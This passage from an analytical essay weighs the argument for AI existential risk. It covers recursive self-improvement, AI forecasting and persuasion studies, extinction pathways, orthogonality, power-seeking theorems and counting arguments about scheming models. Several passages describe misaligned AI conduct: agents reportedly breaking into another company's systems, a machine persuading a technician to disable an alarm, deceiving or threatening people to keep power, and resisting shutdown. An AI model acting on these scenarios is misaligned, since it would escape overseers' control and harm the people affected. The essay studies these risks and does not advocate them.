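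Chollet also claimed that bottlenecks prevent real systems from growing exponentially by improving themselves. MIRI answers that world GDP has done exactly that, which refutes the claim as he put it. But exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, growing a thousandfold takes almost 350 years. The growth has also needed ever more research. Bloom and colleagues, in a passage quoted by EdCentral, write that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate.

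His least plausible claim is that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If they weren't, companies would have little reason to pay researchers so much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. MIRI imagines researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might go 50 times faster. Even if that number is wrong, it would be odd if progress didn't speed up at all.

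### AI in the laboratory

Most of the evidence that AI now does AI research comes from the companies that sell it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The company has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

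These two findings are consistent. Even if Claude finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. Claude presumably helps with the rest too, so the real figure could be higher. But the calculation shows why a company can automate a large share of its research before the overall pace changes much.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting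 four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

An outside test found a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with a newer OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. These case studies suggest that agents are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones to do and what the results mean, though two cases can't establish how often this happens. This kind of judgement is hard to train because nobody can check it automatically.

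Naam, who used Intel as his example years ago, asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) why the explosion had not shown up in the data. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives him some support. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear sign of acceleration. Spending on chips grew enormously over the same period, so AI's own contribution is hard to separate from the effect of that spending. A steady rise also doesn't rule out a runaway process. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and it can improve rapidly without crossing it.

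Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly, using Epoch's index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Both numbers are uncertain, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also say there is ample evidence that the gain has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their lead author works at METR, which helped to pay for the research and is not an AI company.

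In a paper published in September, more than twenty researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Even with that automation, whether progress ran away would depend on how much the additional research improved AI and on how many experiments the available chips allowed.

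An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where a program can check the result, without improving as fast at running a business or persuading a government. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could spread from optimising algorithms to mathematics and programming in general, since results there are also easy to check, while tasks that need scarce real-world data lag behind. Chalmers faced the same open question about programming. A narrow acceleration would be less dangerous than a general one, though it could include breaking into computers, where success is also easy to check.

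### The risk argument without an explosion

Without an intelligence explosion, strong AI would lack its quickest route to decisive power over people, which premise 2 of the risk argument says it will gain. Bostrom thought that if one project reached superintelligence within days or months, it could dominate the world before anyone else caught up. Thorstad points out that slower progress gives rival projects time to compete and everyone else time to learn how the systems behave. The extra time also makes premise 5, that people will fail to stop the machine, less likely to be true.

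Thorstad thinks that anyone who gives up the claim of an intelligence explosion also has to explain how a less powerful machine could destroy humanity. Showing that it could cause a financial crisis or misfire some weapons isn't enough, since even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not kill everyone. It is fair to ask this of people who predict extinction, but those who fear only a permanent loss of control have less to prove.

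The other premises do not depend on runaway self-improvement. People could build strong AI through ordinary research, with AI as one tool among many. A machine's goals could conflict with ours even if it only slowly became able to pursue them.

Thorstad's last point is that a slower threat is probably more distant, so later generations could deal with it using better knowledge and more money. But progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month instead of a year, AI software would still improve a thousandfold in about four and a half years.

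## Would superior intelligence give a machine power over people?

Superior intelligence would give a machine some power over people, but how much depends on what the machine can access and what people let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject premise 2 of the risk argument, that strong AI will gain decisive power, though they don't expect AI research to stall. They think most limits on a machine's power lie outside the machine, in laws, institutions and habits, so improving the program will not remove them. They also made two predictions about what AI will never do much better than people. Experiments and tournaments in 2026 were the first serious tests of both.

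### Intelligence and power

In their essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare across species on a single scale. They prefer to ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of a few thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger organisations. A machine would therefore have to outdo people who have all of these and whose tools include other AI systems.

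The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, mocks the first part of this argument. Its reply, which Alexander helped write, cites a 2017 joke paper that used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than either. This is a fair answer to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't address the point about power, because a brilliant person in a prison cell can still do very little.

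### Why inventions spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new AI capability has to pass through four stages before it changes society, and that each stage has its own speed limit. The examples of products and adaptation below come partly from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which were based on the AI Snake Oil paper, and from his interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

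- **Methods.** Researchers invent a technique, such as the large language model. They tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Learning more about medicines or economic policy also takes experiments on people, which no society will let anyone speed up at will.
- **Products.** A company turns the technique into something useful, such as a program that helps people write code. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken over two decades, because developers had to show that the cars were safe on some roads before they could collect data on harder ones.
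- **Early adoption.** Individuals work out what the product is good for. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.
- **Adaptation.** Firms, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Factory owners gained little from electricity while they merely swapped a central steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

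Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

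Because of these limits, they expect the effects of AI to take decades. A later guide to their views, in the same newsletter (by then renamed AI as Normal Technology), applies this reasoning to AI that improves itself. A machine with a better design would still need permission to run a drug trial, and would still depend on hospitals to reorganise their wards.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious institutions, when the most reckless ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it questions. Doctors also started using chatbots without waiting for hospitals to buy an approved system. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical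 decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to a tool without using it heavily. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which many doctors used AI, but often just to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 per cent used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys measured different things, and neither shows how much doctors rely on AI's answers.

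The AI Futures Project's better argument is that the scenario in *AI 2027* requires only AI companies, governments and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies already use their own newest models, and in 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth 800 million dollars with four AI companies. If one of these groups gave a machine enough authority, the machine could gain power over people even if hospitals were slow to adopt AI.

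Slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to give machines. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. The power a machine gains by stealing access still depends on what the stolen system controls, which may be a database rather than a power station. But as people connect more machinery to networks, a machine that breaks in could take control of more of it.

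Even if adoption is slow, people may not always stay in control. If they spend fifty years handing decisions to machines, they may struggle to take those decisions back. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to see that far ahead. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

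### Why foresight is expensive

Some limits on a machine's power come from physics. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. Even a machine with unlimited memory and computing power has to obey physical laws, so it could not predict a chaotic system, such as the weather, far ahead. Tiny differences in such a system grow exponentially until they change the whole system.

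Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial measurements are wrong by e₀, then after t days the forecast is wrong by

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

If the initial error in a weather forecast, e₀, doubles every two days, it reaches the size that makes the forecast useless, E, after 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days. Suppose a superintelligence made the initial measurements a million times more accurate. A million is about 2²⁰, so the error would need 20 more doublings to reach E, and the forecast would stay useful for only about 40 more days. Another millionfold improvement would add just 40 more. In the real atmosphere the gain would be even smaller, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

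Human affairs can be just as sensitive to detail. In Sarajevo in 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to the man who then shot him. No analysis of European politics could have predicted that.

But an agent that acts on the world often doesn't need long forecasts. A helmsman holds a course by correcting it every few seconds, without knowing what the waves will be like in an hour. In the example above, a machine that could measure the system every two days and push it back on course would never face an error more than twice the initial one. It could also choose plans that work in many possible futures, such as copying itself to a thousand computers so that it wouldn't need to know which of them were going to fail.

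A machine can make up for limited foresight by adjusting its plans as it goes, but only if it can see the results of its actions quickly, has enough influence to correct them and survives its early mistakes. Earning money or building up a following meets these conditions fairly well. A secret plot to seize power may not, because a failed attempt would warn everyone. Limited foresight is therefore an obstacle to the long, perfectly timed schemes in some stories about superintelligence, but much less of one to a machine that gains influence step by step.

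### Can AI forecast better than experts?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think that chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that good teams are already close to the limit. A computer can win at chess by calculating far more than its opponent, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more calculation helps much in forecasting an election.

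They accept that better data, such as better polls, can move the limit on prediction. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) also criticises the usual division of errors into those that better methods can remove and those that nothing can. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie near human performance. Someone writing in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later found "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, and then found that teams of them did better still.

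The forecasting site Metaculus ran the closest test of the prediction between January and April 2026. It put 297 questions to 173 AI systems, and 99 of the same questions to ten professional forecasters. It then combined the best AI systems' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. The AI team finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the previous comparison, in spring 2025, the AI team had lost by 20 points. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

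An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Earlier in the summer, forecasters on Metaculus had given an AI win a 15 per cent chance, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported. But the cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that competes in the cup, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that success in such tournaments is more like an exhibition result than a strict head-to-head test.

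The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. However, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* points out that the institute last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions. Some earlier papers claimed parity after testing AI on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions those results because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

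The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. AI did not clearly beat a team of trained people in any of these results, and many of the questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, had nothing to do with geopolitics. But AI closed almost the whole gap in a year, and a further gain of a few points would refute the prediction unless the human teams improved too.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human forecasters to improve, since AI gives people better tools as well. This makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that can consult the best AI forecaster should rarely do worse than the AI alone. If such help counts as a simple tool, the prediction can hardly fail, but it would then do little to reassure people who had no such AI or could not trust theirs.

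Skill at ordinary forecasting questions may also be a poor guide to skill at planning, because to plan, a machine has to predict what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. Alexander wrote in November, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions. But AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best people on such questions.

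Nobody knows how much better than people AI could become at forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sport and 6 per cent for film takings. These small margins support Narayanan and Kapoor, though sports results are hard to predict partly because leagues keep teams evenly matched. Alexander also estimates that if a market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would, on average, give it a chance of between 54 and 62 per cent. These figures are rough guesses, based partly on how far chess programs have outdone people.

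A small advantage can still be valuable if a machine uses it thousands of times. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. AI can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours for each. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money.

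### Can AI persuade better than experts?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The largest relevant study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included four experiments and almost 19,000 conversations. Most of its authors work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute.

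In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much further opinions moved after these conversations than after a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

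| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 human experts, who included four world champion debaters, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the most persuasive won £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

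Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were bad at noticing which were false.

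In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

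None of this quite refutes the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interest. Donating to charity is an action and costs the giver money, but people can be glad to have helped. A direct test would have to compare how often an AI and a skilled fraudster could talk people out of their savings or passwords, and few ethics committees would allow it.

The results do undermine the reason behind the prediction, which was that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, because they are not close to it in text conversations with strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that speed gave computers a decisive advantage in chess but not in tasks like persuasion, and speed turned out to matter a great deal. It is unknown whether speed would matter as much face to face, or against a friend whom the listener already trusts.

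Persuasion that fades may be enough for a machine seeking power. If it needs a technician to switch off an alarm, the technician has to believe it for only a few minutes. It could approach thousands of technicians at once and would need only one to agree, though each refusal would risk exposing it. Winning the lasting loyalty of a whole population would be much harder, unless repeated conversations sustained the effect, which nobody has yet tested.

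### From harm to extinction

Even a machine with great influence would find it hard to kill everyone. Marcus complained that nobody on the other side had seriously explained how it could, but Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon had at least examined the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for the American research institute RAND. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and could neither show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these ways nor rule it out.

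Killing everyone would be difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a machine would then have to find them. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors too. Making the planet too hot to live on would require producing powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, which would be hard to hide. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have it as an objective, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running without human maintenance.

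No AI meets the last of these conditions today. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and data centres need replacement parts. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using equipment that only one Dutch company sells. If everyone died tomorrow, the computers would probably lose power within weeks. A machine that aimed to survive, or had any other goal that took longer than those few weeks, would have a strong reason not to kill the people who kept it running.

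This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future, but it doesn't show that people would stay in control. A dictator depends on soldiers, farmers and engineers, yet they can't easily remove him, because each risks a great deal by acting alone. A machine could likewise keep power by paying, deceiving or threatening people. If it kept power permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

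The machine's dependence on people might also end. In *AI 2027*, the machine kills people only after it has robots and factories that can do their work. That story is consistent with Marcus's claim that no AI could kill everyone now. Robots are still clumsy outside controlled settings, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect fully automatic mines, power stations and chip factories to take decades. The AI Futures Project admits that AI faces more barriers in industry than in office work, but expects AI to help people overcome them. People would have good commercial reasons to build automatic factories, so a machine would not have to trick them into it.

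## Would a strong AI want anything that harms people?

Intelligence alone would not make a machine want to harm people, nor would it stop the machine from wanting to. A machine able to do serious damage would still need a reason to do it. According to premises 3 and 4 of the risk argument, strong AI would have one, because it will pursue goals and those goals will conflict with human interests. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to show this from general facts about goals, without looking at how people build AI. Their arguments are weaker than they first seemed, so whether a strong AI would want anything that harms people depends mostly on how companies train it.

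### The drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. Evolution gave us both because our ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, but engineers don't need to build that will into a machine. Pinker similarly wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

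They are probably right about where the human drive comes from, although a language model learns from human writing and could imitate human ambitions too. But the warning does not depend on such a drive. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that intelligent agents that plan ahead will seek power because it helps them achieve whatever other goals they have. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole planet, including the people on it, into computers. It would do this without any wish to rule, because the task calls for more computing power than people would willingly give it.

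Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is close to the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a brilliant machine need not want power, but it also need not want people to survive.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis by arguing that members of an intelligent social species might be loyal to their group or care about their reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about such things at all. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which quotes this passage, accepts that it makes inhuman goals possible but complains that people go on to treat hostile goals as likely. The complaint is fair, because showing that a strong AI will probably have dangerous goals requires a further argument.

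Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the warning goes wrong earlier, by using "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal. A chess program has plenty of it but doesn't consider bribing its opponent or evaluate whether chess is worth playing, so it could have any goal without threatening anyone. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which lets people look beyond the task at hand. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with this ability could also reflect on its goals, and so might reject a terrible one. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis is true only of the kind of intelligence that isn't dangerous, and the argument is invalid. This would give some support to Mitchell's hope that a superintelligent system would not disregard human values.

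The best reply is that skill at choosing means is enough for both premises. Bribing the opponent is another means of winning, and a machine that searched widely enough would find it without any moral reflection. The machine could also reflect on its goal and still keep it, because it may have no standard for judging that goal except the goals it already has. A good confidence trickster understands why people think fraud is wrong, and this helps him cheat them.

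Müller and Cannon's conclusion would be secure if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey. Some philosophers believe such truths exist. But many intelligent people accept a moral argument without changing their behavior, so it would be rash to count on a machine to act on the moral truths it discovers.

### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that dangerous behaviour is likely, not just possible. They wanted to answer critics who think people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human.

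A small example contains the main idea. Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons. The red button switches it off for good, which leaves the world in one particular final state. If it presses the green button, it stays on and can choose among three other final states. Each of the four states has a reward, which is a random number from the same continuous distribution, independent of the other three. The machine always does whatever leads to the highest reward it can get. Each state has the same chance of carrying the highest reward, so green is the better button with probability 3/4. If green led to n final states instead of three, the probability would be

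n / (n + 1)

With 99 states it would be 99 per cent.

The theorem doesn't assume that rewards are random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the red button's state in six of these and to one of the green button's states in the other 18, so most of the assignments favour staying on. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that most reward functions favour an action.

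"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well a perfect agent could do on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states gets 2/3. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is left in a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

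Turner and colleagues conclude that such an agent would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They conjecture, but do not prove, that it would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They say they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others, and that their results cover only agents that choose perfectly in finite environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

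### Random goals and trained goals

Other calculations with random goals give less alarming results. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He finds no tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, which are also on Bostrom's list. The tendencies he finds can be slight. In one kind of decision he models, an agent with three options chooses each with a probability of at least 1/4. Gallow concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to keep desires unchanged, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

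Thorstad, who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, criticised the power-seeking theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and returned to them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. The argument for risk requires machines that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and the theorems do not establish that.

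His most effective objection is that the theorems count states separately even when the differences between them are trivial. Suppose engineers change the red button so that, before the machine goes silent for ever, it can choose one of nine pictures to leave on its screen. Red now leads to nine final states and green still leads to three, so the earlier calculation is reversed and red is better with probability 9/12, or 3/4. Thorstad's own example is a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make machines safe by building a big enough Dreamland. But a clever machine might notice that all the sheep are much the same and value them equally, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, in Dreamland or outside it.

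A defender of the theorem could answer that differences between states of the real world matter to far more goals than differences between pictures on a screen. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to work without such a claim.

Thorstad also denies that rearranging rewards helps predict what a particular agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but if those two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime. That doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random, just as developers don't choose a system's training at random.

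Turner no longer accepts this use of his work, and he regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied the theory to trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that they generally don't, because reward in training controls how strongly each update changes the system, and a system can learn from rewards without wanting them.

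The theorem therefore gives little indication of how likely a trained system is to seek power. It does answer the objection that the argument treats machines as human, since the machine with two buttons has no human urges and still has a reason to stay on under most of the rewards.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that instrumental convergence is partly true. He considers an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result by its own standards. One position gives the agent more power than another if it can do everything it could do in the other position and more. If such an agent's goals are random, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power would improve its chances of success whatever its goals, as more money or computing power might, it will almost certainly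 choose that position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Few real choices are so simple, because most open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His proof works with three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows why. In a position we can call Shield, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, Spear, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the rest.

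| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it with Shield | Chance of getting it with Spear |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To reach one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers Shield if it is easy to please and Spear if it is hard to please. Judging which position offers more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

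Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not be in a better position, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents of this kind would therefore seek it if they had a good chance of getting it, unless they were already content with their prospects or would have to give up too much in the attempt. But in a world where many people and machines keep one another in check, seeking power is risky and can make an agent lose other things it values. Tarsney thinks we could then predict relatively little about what machines will do from instrumental convergence.

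Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 2. The more power a machine could realistically gain, the more confidently we can predict that it would want that power. If laws, rivals and its need for human help keep decisive power out of reach, the prediction is much weaker.

Tarsney does not claim that real machines will have random goals, and says it is unclear whether giving them good ones will be hard. A machine might also dislike power for its own sake. Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone, either. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not give way.

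### Counting hidden goals

Some researchers fear a machine that hides its goals. A "schemer" is a system that behaves well in training only so that people will trust it, and then pursues other aims when it gets the chance. Such a system would pass its tests, so its good behaviour would be no evidence of good goals. The most common argument that training will produce schemers is a counting argument, which Turner quotes in Carlsmith's version. In outline:

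1. To score well in training, an honest system needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well for now.
3. So among the systems that score well, there are more possible schemers than honest ones.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. It sees only a small sample of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, and there are about 20,000 possible answers to each pair. A vast number of functions give the right answers on that sample, and nearly all of them give nonsense on the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost never get a new sum right.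 But networks do learn to add. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so it is a mistake to count them as equally likely.

According to Turner, Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that counting functions this way is invalid. But Hubinger said his own version of the argument had always counted either the possible settings of a network's internal numbers or programs, with simpler programs given more weight. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them, and that an argument about programs in general is even less relevant to neural networks.

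Belrose and Pope have refuted the argument as Carlsmith stated it. But a schemer is harder to catch than a network that has merely memorised examples of addition. The memorising network gets new sums wrong, while a schemer handles new tasks correctly until it decides to stop. The success of neural networks shows that training favours regular patterns over random ones, but not whether "do what people want" is a more natural pattern for a network to learn than "do what people want while they are watching".

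Turner's reassurance is also limited to systems that companies train mostly to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. A commenter asked him about training a system for a very long time by trial and error on rich tasks, until it learned to pursue outcomes in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he thought it might not lead to disaster. Companies have since moved in that direction because they want models that can reason at length and finish long tasks on their own.

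### Weak goals and slightly wrong values

Even if a machine has goals, it may not pursue them relentlessly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the alarming arguments mostly concern "utility maximisers", which always do whatever best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes. No real machine can do this, because the calculations would take too long. Many systems could instead be what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which push towards a result in familiar situations but do not look for strange new ways to achieve it or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. For example, an AI system might try to make Walmart more profitable by planning stock and forecasting sales. It would never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because it has learned to act like a shop manager.

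Grace thinks customers would often prefer such systems, just as employers tend to prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If powerful maximisers are as hard to direct as the warning says, they will also cause their owners smaller problems, which is a reason not to buy them. She admits that customers also have an incentive to choose a machine that can work out its own strategy, because it saves a person the effort.

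Those incentives have grown stronger since 2022, when Grace could describe a future in which people mainly wanted systems that turned one input into one output. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and customers pay for them partly because they find their own way around obstacles. That ability can also lead agents to do things nobody wanted, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

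Grace also doubts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous. People disagree about what matters, so human values cover a range, and a machine whose values fell within it would rule no worse than some other person would. Yudkowsky had argued that value is "fragile" because, if one part were left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the ideal future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. An AI system that has learned from many photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory may. If machines learn our values as well as they have learned our faces, the errors may be small.

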